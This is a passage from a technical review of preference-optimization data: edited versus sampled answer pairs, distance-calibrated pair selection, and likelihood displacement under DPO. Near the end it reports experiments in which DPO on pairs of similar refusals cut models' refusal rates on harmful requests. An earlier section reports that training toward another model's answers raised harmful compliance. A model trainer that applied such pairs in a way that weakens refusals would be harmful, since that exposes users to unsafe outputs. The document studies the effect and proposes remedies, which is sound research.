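The paper describes the revisions as the best contrasts "by a wide margin", but their margin over the model's own samples is small. A revision was only 12% closer to the original than a second, independent answer from the same model would have been. In an average pair of original and revision, more than half of the distinct tokens appeared in only one of the two texts.

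D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print a sample pair about Parisian restaurants. In the original answer of roughly 800 characters, Llama writes that 2 of the 5 restaurants in a table are in Paris, and one line later that 3 are. Changing a single digit would have fixed the error. GPT-4-turbo changed it but also reworded the introduction, added a percentage, removed the closing question and expanded the conclusion. The two texts diverge after 15 words, long before the error, so hardly any of the gradient cancels exactly.

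This is partly a result of the instructions. Asking for clearer, more engaging answers gives the editor a reason to change every sentence, whatever it is told about copying. CLAIR is better understood as a test of directed rewriting than of minimal editing. The differences between an answer and its revision are mostly attempted improvements, while those between two samples are mostly due to chance, and neither measure in the table distinguishes the two kinds. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much revision is best, and suggest making versions of the dataset with increasingly heavy revisions.

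### Splitting the pairs up

An experiment in an appendix bears on whether pairing itself matters. APO-zero is a sum of two separate terms, one for each answer, so the researchers were able to treat the two answers as unrelated training items. They called this variant APO-zero-unpaired. Its loss terms are the same, but an answer and its revision usually fall into different training steps.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this to hurt revisions. A model's probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero over its own samples:

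$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

In the revision dataset, the rejected answers are ordinary samples from Llama, so lowering their probability has no effect on average at the first step. The expected update is therefore the same as for SFT on the revisions. The original answer is still useful because it cancels noise. A revision contains much of Llama's incidental phrasing, which pushes the parameters in a random direction. Lowering the probability of the original, which contains much of the same phrasing, pushes them the opposite way. The noise only cancels if both answers are in the same step.

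The results for APO-zero match this. The table gives the average change over all checkpoints, first on the June version of MixEval-Hard and then on the August version.

| Loss | Revisions, paired | Revisions, split | Own samples, paired | Own samples, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | +2.93, +4.39 | −1.49, +1.13 | +0.02, +2.19 | +1.31, +3.92 |
| KTO | +0.79, +2.92 | +1.47, +4.12 | −0.51, +1.13 | +1.28, +2.70 |

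Splitting the pairs lowered the scores for revisions by 4.4 and 3.3 points and raised the scores for own samples. In the KTO row, however, revisions did slightly better after the split, so a model can evidently learn something from them when they aren't paired with their originals. Own samples still gained more from the split than revisions did, but two loss functions with one run each are weak evidence for the mechanism.

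### How large the advantage is

The headline figure of 7.65 points comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers picked using the same questions that produced the score. This favours runs whose scores fluctuate. A score near 45% on 988 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so some checkpoints will look a few points better than they are.

The averages are a safer comparison than the best checkpoints. When each dataset is paired with the paired loss that gives it the highest average, revisions lead the model's own samples by 1.3 points in both the June version (2.93 to 1.60) and the August version (4.39 to 3.06). Including the split losses reduces the August lead to about half a point. The advantage seems to be around one point rather than the three suggested by the best checkpoints, and it could be smaller still, because the results come from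 a single model and apparently one run per setting.

The gain was also uneven across tests. On the 267 June questions from TriviaQA, which asks for facts, the best model trained on revisions improved from 34.3% to 49.2%. That accounts for about 4 of the 7.65 points gained. On the 231 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the same model fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The best models from the other three datasets also rose on TriviaQA and fell on MMLU. Training on general chat prompts is unlikely to have taught Llama that many new facts, so it may have changed how the model answers more than the facts it has learned.

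The own-sample baseline was also a weak version of on-policy training. Llama wrote only two answers per prompt, so the judge often had no good answer to pick. Llama also wrote these answers only once, before 18 passes of training. A developer with the same budget for GPT-4-turbo could have sampled more answers or sampled new ones between rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether revisions would still have done better than that.

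### Later evidence on strong authors and anchored losses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested the design of the control more widely in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using GPT-4o's answers as preferred and the model's own as rejected. Average scores on five general tests were within two points of those from training each model on its own judged samples. However, the models trained towards GPT-4o's answers were less safe. They complied fully with 30% to 66% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 29% for those trained on their own samples.

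Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from those of the model being trained almost perfectly, and that the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. They conclude that the models learned to recognise an author's style instead of what made an answer safe. In a similar dataset where people chose the preferred answers, matching the two sides for length, format or relevance didn't help. However, although a reward model ranked the self-generated answers for safety, nothing guaranteed that GPT-4o's answer was the safer one in its pair. Wang and colleagues didn't test revisions, which keep more of the model's style but could still carry a recognisable habit, such as GPT-4-turbo's tendency to write grander conclusions.

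*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports contrary evidence. Better preferred answers raised AlpacaEval scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between the two answers was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were held fixed. The paper also proves that if the preferred answers are fixed and the policy keeps generating new rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ nearly reduces to SFT with a KL penalty, because of the same averaging to zero described above. On UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods raised Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT from 12.7 to 37.6 and 35.8 respectively.

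On that account, Stronger Preferred should have worked about as well with DPO as with SFT. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment, it lost 5.00 points with DPO and gained 2.45 with SFT, probably because the rejected answers never changed. Once the policy has moved away from those answers, they are no longer its own samples, so the updates from them stop averaging to zero and the harm can build up over 18 passes. Fresh rejected answers might prevent the control's loss, and they might also help revisions under DPO.

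Models can also learn from pairs of very different answers, even when the better answer isn't good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports DPO training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs whose preferred answers came from small models. Training with preferred answers from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct worked about as well as training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose preferred answers were much better, and scored 0.4 points higher on average. Preferred answers from a Llama model that was worse at arithmetic than Tülu still raised Tülu's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by 5.5 points. DPO probably helped because it can learn from the gap between two answers without making weak answers more probable.

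The anchored losses are more widely used than the revisions. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers aligned with APO, without edited answers, after APO beat DPO in their internal tests. For the model's reasoning mode, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) includes APO-zero among its candidate losses for speech models and gives the same condition for using it, that the preferred examples should be worth learning from.

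## Closer pairs chosen or built from existing answers

The two answers in an edited pair are usually closer than two independent samples, and the editor has also chosen how they differ. The Llama 3 experiment couldn't separate these two advantages well, partly because its revisions were only 12% closer to the originals than second samples were. If the benefit comes only from closeness, a developer can pick two similar samples instead of editing one.

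### A score for useful differences

Huang and Goyal propose a score for choosing such pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM). It is high when two answers differ a lot in quality and little in anything else:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

$r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, which is the preferred answer's score from a reward model minus the rejected answer's. $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap in log-probability under the reference model. Subtracting 0.5 makes the score zero when the two answers are equally good.

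Two invented pairs each have a reward margin of 0.04, which makes the numerator 0.01. In the close pair, the edit distance is 20 and the log-probabilities differ by 4, so DCRM is 0.01/25, or 0.0004. In the distant pair, the edit distance is 400 and the log-probabilities differ by 99, so DCRM is 0.01/500, or 0.00002. The distant pair would need a reward margin of about 0.85 to match the close pair's DCRM.

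One weakness is that both distances are raw totals, not adjusted for length, so two short answers can count as close even if they share almost no words.

### Three kinds of dataset

Huang and Goyal used DPO to train three small chat models on pairs for 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They compared three kinds of dataset:

- Same source: one model writes five answers to each prompt, and the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones form the pair.
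- Two sources, ranked: two models write one answer each, and the reward model picks the better one.
- Two sources, fixed: the texts are the same as in the ranked version, but the stronger model's answer is always the preferred one.

The table shows results for two of the models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. DCRM values are dataset averages multiplied by 100,000, and win rates are length-corrected AlpacaEval scores with GPT-4o mini as judge.

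| Source of the answers | Llama 2: DCRM | Llama 2: win rate | Llama 3.2: DCRM | Llama 3.2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 12.57 | | 14.15 |
| The model itself | 4.54 | 22.36 | 7.53 | 22.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 19.59 | 3.81 | 27.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.87 | 15.89 | 3.15 | 24.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.59 | 15.49 | 1.68 | 19.43 |
| Gemma and Mistral, ranked | 1.13 | 14.13 | 1.17 | 20.01 |
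| Gemma and Mistral, fixed | 0.43 | 13.26 | 0.44 | 10.31 or 17.79 |

(The paper gives two different figures for the last entry.)

Across these and some further datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with −0.51 for edit distance alone, −0.55 for the difference in log-probability and 0.43 for the reward margin. DCRM had the strongest correlation, but its lead over the log-probability difference could be due to chance, since the comparison covers a few dozen trained models at most. On two other chat benchmarks, DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.49 (Arena-Hard) and 0.20 (MT-Bench).

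These correlations can't show that closeness caused the improvement, because closeness varies with the source of the answers. Two samples from one model are close, but they also share a style, and they are on-policy if that model is the one being trained. Answers from two different models are further apart and differ consistently in style. Llama 2 learned to use more emojis when it was trained on pairs in which Gemma's answer was always preferred to Mistral's.

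Two comparisons in the table show that other factors matter too. The ranked and fixed datasets contain the same pairs of texts, so the distances are identical and only the labels differ, yet the fixed version did worse. Llama 3.2 also learned most from Llama-3-8B's samples, although their DCRM was half that of its own samples, probably because the larger model wrote better answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that a bigger contrast between two answers helps mainly because the preferred answer tends to be better.

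A cleaner experiment would change only one side of the pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) describes a design that varies the method of producing rejected answers but keeps the prompts, preferred answers, starting model and training budget the same.

### Re-pairing the same samples

Huang and Goyal also ran a more direct test, which they call best-of-$N^2$ pairing. They kept the same prompts and samples but paired the two answers with the highest DCRM instead of the two with the largest reward margin. For Llama 2's own samples, this reduced the average edit distance from 427 tokens to 370 and the reward margin by about a tenth. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rate for each rule, with the largest margin first.

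| Source of the samples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22.36 → 22.41 | 22.80 → 24.77 | 27.03 → 28.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.49 → 17.42 | 19.43 → 21.73 | 22.96 → 26.71 |
| Two other models | 16.20 → 16.82 | 21.72 → 24.53 | 24.41 → 26.14 |

The closer pairs do better in all nine comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. In the first two rows, the gain can't come from preferred answers that the reward model rates higher, because the old rule already used the highest-scoring sample and the new rule could only pick the same one or a lower-scoring one. This is much better evidence that closeness helps than the correlations are, although the effect is modest.

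Huang and Goyal found that pairing answers by similarity alone helped little. When they paired Llama 2's samples by distance and ignored the reward margin, the win rate rose from 12.57 before training to 14.81, compared with 22.36 under the usual rule. The two most similar samples are often about equally good, so the model has little to learn from comparing them.

### How bad the rejected answer should be

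If a developer pairs the best sample with the worst, drawing more samples widens the quality gap between them. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether this helps. They trained four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. Performance fluctuated or declined, with the clearest decline in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

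They then drew 200 samples per prompt and picked out seven by reward: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest the mean and one or two standard deviations either side of it. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. In most cases, the best pairing was an answer two standard deviations above the mean with an answer two below. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than with the highest-reward and lowest-reward answers. Pairing two good answers, one and two standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.63%.

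Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones, which they describe as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so the rule picks a higher-reward rejected answer than their analysis favours. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 49.1% with this rule, compared with 42.0% for pairing best with worst. But an earlier study had reported 48.2% for pairing best with worst from only five samples, so the extra sampling gained very little.

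Xiao and colleagues measured how much the answers in each pair differed in reward, not in text, so their results don't directly test the effect of textual similarity. Training loss fell lowest on pairs of the best and worst answers, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so obviously bad that a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about what makes a good answer.

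Pairing the best answer with the worst is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it with some added limits, including a ban on pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This limits irrelevant differences in length without requiring the texts to be similar.

### Rewriting one answer towards the other

Selection can only find pairs that a model happened to write. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an independent pair and build a closer one. Their method, BMC, has two steps:

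1. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both answers. It improves the rejected answer with as few changes as possible, using the preferred answer as a guide. The improved copy replaces the preferred answer, and the original rejected answer stays.
2. Training uses a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two texts.

A changed token that the policy gives probability $p$ has weight $1 + \min(1/p, \delta)$, where the cap $\delta$ is between 2 and 3. All other tokens have weight 1. In the example about Australia's capital, with $\delta = 3$, "Canberra" (0.30) would have weight 4 and "Sydney" (0.60) about 2.7. The comma, "not" and "Melbourne" would stay at 1. The weighting therefore reduces gradient dilution but doesn't remove it.

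Jiang and colleagues tested BMC on question answering and mathematics with Llama-2-7B. In these tasks, the rejected answers were the policy's own and the original preferred answers were the official ones, so the rewritten pairs are edited pairs in the usual sense. They also tested BMC on general chat with Llama-3-8B, where other models had written both original answers. The table gives average accuracy for question answering and mathematics, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate for chat.

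| Loss | Pairs | Questions | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| DPO | Rejected answer improved, with guide | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Weighted | Original | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Weighted | Rejected answer improved, with guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Weighted | Rejected answer improved, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Weighted | Preferred answer made worse, with guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
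| Weighted | Preferred answer made worse, no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

The rewriting and the weighting both helped, the rewriting more so. With plain DPO, however, the gain in chat appears only after correcting for length. The model trained on rewritten pairs wrote answers about a quarter shorter, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4%.

Rewriting in the opposite direction, by making the preferred answer worse, was less useful. Under the same weighted loss, it improved on the original pairs in question answering but not in mathematics, and in chat only when GPT-4 could see the real rejected answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating mistakes because they are trained mostly to produce good text. Another possible reason is that, in question answering and mathematics, the rejected answer no longer comes from the policy, so training corrects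 errors that the policy may not make. *VaPR* (2025) still uses this method for models that process images, keeping the rejected answers close to the preferred ones in style and length.

### The same distance with and without editing

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, and trained Llama-3-8B on each group with plain DPO. The model's win rate before training was 7.5%. The closest original pairs, at an average distance of 0.57, raised it only to 7.68%. The best group, at 0.73, reached 10.50%, and the most distant, at 0.95, reached 7.91%. The size of the gradient rose steadily with distance, from 3.3 to 13.0, as expected when fewer terms cancel.

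One group of rewritten pairs had an average distance of 0.56, almost the same as the closest original pairs, but training on it gave 12.54%, a difference of nearly 5 points that closeness can't explain. Similar answers written independently are often similar in quality too, while an editor can improve a text without changing it much. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different prompts and GPT-4 wrote one side of every rewritten pair.

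GPT-4's involvement matters less in question answering and mathematics, because the original preferred answers were the official ones and the rewritten copies could hardly be more correct. Using the copies still improved on plain DPO by 2.1 and 0.8 points, respectively. But the copies also kept much of the policy's own wording, which probably made them more likely under the policy than the official answers. The gains could come from that as much as from the closeness of the pairs.

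### How much an editor changes when asked for little

The instructions in BMC were to make minimal changes, yet the closest group of rewritten pairs still had an average distance of 0.45. For chat answers, nobody knows how much of that distance was necessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) studied a case in which the smallest sufficient edit is known. They took 400 working Python functions, introduced one or two small bugs into each and asked models to repair them. The smallest sufficient repair averaged 1.63 tokens, less than 2% of a typical function.

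The main measure is excess edit distance, the share of the code that a successful repair changes minus the share that the minimal repair would change. Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195 when models were asked only to fix the function. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced it to 0.131 and slightly increased the share of bugs fixed. Models still changed roughly 15% of the code, nearly nine times as much as necessary.

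Excess varied widely between models. With the added request, it was 0.033 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 0.285 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a close relative of a model that Jiang and colleagues tried as an editor, had an excess of 0.153. Much of the unnecessary code consisted of extra validity checks or a new solution to the whole task. However, when a person checked 100 repairs with high excess, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes.

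Stricter instructions considerably reduced the excess for Qwen3-14B. It was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the request to preserve code, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three lines. The share of bugs fixed never fell below the plain request's 79%. Anyone building edited pairs could probably use similar instructions to get much smaller edits, at least where the fault is local.

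Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to make small repairs, using four methods:

- SFT on the exact minimal repairs, which a program produced.
- SFT on the smallest successful repairs among eight of the model's own attempts.
- DPO with the smallest successful attempt as preferred and the largest as rejected.
- Reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests and a penalty for excess edits.

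The table shows how the trained models handled kinds of bugs not seen in training. The last column shows the change on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test.

| Training | Bugs fixed (%) | Excess edit distance | LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, minimal repairs | 45.8 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| SFT, own repairs | 78.0 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 78.7 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

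SFT on the minimal repairs taught the model to fix 93.2% of bugs of the kinds seen in training, but fewer than half of bugs of new kinds. The model seems to have learned to reverse particular bugs more than to repair code with small edits. The other three methods used the model's own attempts and generalised much better. Reinforcement learning had twice as many attempts per program as DPO, but when limited to eight, it still produced smaller edits than DPO and fixed 76.3% of the bugs.

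## Pairs that differ by only a few tokens

Training with DPO on two answers that differ by a single word can make even the preferred answer less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis et al., 2024) linked this effect to small edit distances and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to prevent it. Later that year, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) argued that the cause is how similarly the model represents the two answers internally, which the number of changed words doesn't reliably measure.

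### Shared words after the edit

Pal and colleagues' explanation concerns the words that follow an edit and are the same in both answers. Suppose the preferred answer is "4 + 8 = 12, and half of that is 6", and the rejected answer has 14 in place of 12. The model gives the final "6" a probability of 0.9 after "12" and 0.2 after "14" (both probabilities are invented). DPO pushes the logit of "6" up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one. Each push is 1 minus the token's probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.8. If both pushes carry over fully from one answer to the other, the net push is −0.7, and the model becomes less likely to write "6" after "12", where it is correct.

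Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed token by token what happens with a one-token edit in the middle of an answer, under the same assumptions as Pal and colleagues. In the preferred answer, tokens before the edit keep their probability, the edited token becomes more likely, and every later token becomes less likely. If enough tokens follow the edit, their combined drop in probability outweighs the edited token's rise.

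The argument assumes that the correct word makes the shared ending more probable. This is reasonable for a calculation, where the later steps follow from the right number, but not for the sentence about Australia's capital, where "Melbourne" has a probability of 0.05 after "Canberra, not" and 0.50 after "Sydney, not". In that case the upward push is larger than the downward one, so the same reasoning predicts a gain. The argument also assumes that pushes carry over fully between the two sentences, which can't be exactly true of a model that gives the same word different probabilities in each.

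Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label tweets as positive or negative. The rejected answer was always the preferred one with the label flipped. The preferred answer became more probable when it was only the label, but less probable when the word "sentiment" followed the label. Its probability fell further when the ending was "sentiment based on my judgement".

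They also derived a condition that covers any pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big),$$

where $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far a step that raises one answer also raises the other. The preferred answer becomes less probable when this overlap is larger than the squared length of its own gradient. In a pair of near copies the two quantities are almost equal, so small differences between the gradients decide whether the preferred answer rises or falls.

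### When the whole answer is one word

Razin and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred answer can also fall when no words follow it. They used one-token answers to prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in that token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

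| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Other meanings that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to answers much worse than the preferred one, as in the other rows.

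An example with three tokens shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.3, "Never" 0.3 and "Yes" 0.4, and DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". If training can move each logit freely, the first step raises the logit of "No" by one unit and lowers that of "Never" by one unit. The change in a token's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For "No" this is

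$$1 - (0.3 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1) = 1.$$

With other starting probabilities it is $1 - p_{\text{No}} + p_{\text{Never}}$, which is never negative. With free logits, the preferred token can only gain.

A real model computes every logit from the same hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, so it can't adjust each logit independently. Each token's logit is the inner product of $h$ with that token's output vector. Suppose the output vectors are fixed at (1, 0) for "No", (1, −0.2) for "Never" and (0, 1) for "Yes", so training can change only $h$. The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" grows fastest if $h$ moves along the difference between their vectors, (0, 0.2). The first coordinate cancels because the two words share it, so the difference points in the same direction as the vector for "Yes", and moving $h$ along it also raises the logit of "Yes".

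| Token | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Probability once "No" is twice as likely as "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | −0.068 | 0.02 |
| Never | −0.040 | −0.108 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +0.200 | +0.132 | 0.97 |

The middle columns give the initial rates of change per unit of step. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as DPO requires, but both lose probability to "Yes". The logit of "Yes" rises five times as fast as the logit of "Never" falls, so halving "Never" relative to "No" multiplies the weight of "Yes" by $2^5 = 32$. Yuan and colleagues' condition gives the same result, since the overlap between the gradients (0.344) exceeds the squared length of the preferred token's gradient (0.276).

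Training would not stop there either, because with $\beta = 0.1$, the factor that scales each DPO update has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.48 by the time "No" is twice as likely as "Never". *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) warns that such strong updates can do harm when two answers are very similar. Throughout training, the model ranks the pair correctly but becomes less likely to write either answer. For this reason, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cautions that accurate ranking doesn't establish that a model's own answers have improved.

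The example depends on holding the output vectors fixed. If they trained at the same rate as the hidden state, they would add an upward push of 0.083 to "No" at the first step, slightly more than the fall of 0.068. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never falls when the hidden state is fixed and only the output vectors train. This counts against an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who studied that setting. They attributed displacement to the downward push on the rejected answer, which moves probability to tokens that are already likely. In that setting, the upward push on the preferred token outweighs this effect, so displacement must involve changes in the hidden state.

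### A similarity score from hidden states

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, which should predict more displacement. The formula is Yuan and colleagues' condition with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. It comes from an analysis that treats every hidden state as freely trainable and gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets all the coefficients to 1 because they were mostly positive in the models Razin and colleagues examined.

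To compare this score with edit distance, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by each measure and took 512 pairs from each of five points in each ranking, from least to most similar. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on each subset separately. The CHES ranking matched the amount of displacement perfectly. The preferred answers became more probable after training on low-scoring pairs and much less probable after training on high-scoring ones. Edit distance was not a useful predictor, and the preferred answers became more probable at almost every point in its ranking. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset.

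The result shows that edit distance is a poor guide in ordinary preference data. It doesn't refute Pal and colleagues' claim about very small edits, because UltraFeedback's answers come from separate generations and few of its pairs can resemble a one-word correction.

The raw CHES score also depends partly on length. Almost all inner products between hidden states are positive in current models, so a longer rejected answer adds positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data with a version that divides by the answers' lengths.

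### Training a model to refuse

They used that version in a safety experiment. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every harmful request in SORRY-Bench, a set of prompts that a safe model should decline. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer; otherwise, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs from 85% of the prompts.

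The training was meant to increase refusals, but on the training prompts the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved from both refusals to compliant answers.

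Pairs of two non-refusals could also have caused the fall in the refusal rate, since they reward one harmful answer over another. When Razin and colleagues trained on each kind of pair separately, training only on pairs of refusals lowered the rate about as much as the full dataset did, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

### Few changed words and small changes in meaning

These pairs were not edits at all. Both answers were independent samples from the model being trained, and they could differ in most of their words. The number of changed words and the size of the change in meaning are separate properties of a pair:

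| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Few tokens differ | "No" and "Never" | "Sydney" and "Canberra" as the capital |
| Most tokens differ | two refusals in different words | a refusal and a harmful answer |

Razin and colleagues got their worst results from pairs with similar meanings, while Pal and colleagues' argument concerns pairs with few changed tokens and a shared ending, whatever the change means. A corrected fact may carry both risks. It changes few tokens, and although it changes the meaning of the sentence a lot, a model may still represent "Sydney" and "Canberra" in much the same way, as Australian cities. Training would then reinforce whatever distinguishes Canberra from Sydney, which might also make "Ottawa" or another capital more likely. The CHES score can detect this kind of similarity, but edit distance and a human reader might both miss it.

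The distinction helps explain why closer pairs did better in Huang and Goyal's experiment, because those pairs still differed by hundreds of tokens and had to differ in quality. Some researchers have trained successfully on pairs that differ in one token, so a tiny edit doesn't always backfire.

### Protecting the preferred answer

DPO-Positive adds a penalty to the DPO loss, based on the preferred answer's implicit reward $\hat r_w$:

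$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_w)\big).$$

The penalty is zero unless the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. When that happens, the penalty multiplies the upward push on the preferred answer by $1+\lambda$ and leaves the push on the rejected answer unchanged. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to whole numbers from 5 to 500. When $\lambda$ is 5 and the penalty applies, the opening shared by both answers in an edited pair is pushed up six times as strongly as it is pushed down, so training starts to resemble SFT on the preferred answer, much as it does with the anchored loss APO-zero.

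In the three-token example, DPO-Positive with small steps would hold "No" at about 0.30 while "Never" declined. The probability taken from "Never" would still go to "Yes", because the penalty keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling but doesn't control answers outside the pair.

Yuan and colleagues confirmed the main effect on TL;DR, where the preferred summaries became less probable under DPO and more probable under DPO-Positive. The developers of Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model, chose DPO-Positive for their preference training. One reason, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), is that DPO can lower the preferred answer's probability when the two answers barely differ.

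Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that DPO-Positive doesn't remove the underlying problem, because its loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero and the preferred answer's stays where it was. They also criticise the simpler remedy, adding an SFT term for the preferred answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, this term pushes up the preferred answer's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does. A much smaller weight doesn't prevent displacement, and a much larger one pulls the policy far from the reference model.

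The Bounded-DPO loss replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. This limits how much the policy can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. For a single pair, the preferred answer provably keeps at least a fixed share of its starting probability, provided the loss falls at every step. That share equals the reference model's weight in the mixture, so with equal weights the preferred answer could still lose half its starting probability.

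### Filtering pairs or changing their loss

Razin and colleagues recommend removing pairs with high CHES scores. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering increased refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Filtering this heavily is practical when a model can easily generate more pairs. It would be a poor choice for human corrections, especially if the smallest corrections have the highest scores.

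Fodeh and colleagues keep such pairs and protect individual tokens instead. They train models to extract labeled records from text, a task where correct and incorrect outputs may differ by only one label. They build the rejected outputs by changing a label or link in the correct record, or by adding or deleting a record. About 60% of their pairs imitate mistakes that the model made on held-out data, and the rest come from ambiguities that experts identified. Their loss adds an SFT-like term only for preferred tokens that the model is unsure about, since DPO is most likely to make these less probable. On SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts, this improved the measures of labels and links by 11.59% relative to SFT, and it beat the strongest variants of DPO in every comparison. Pairs that differ by a few tokens can evidently be useful if the loss protects those tokens.

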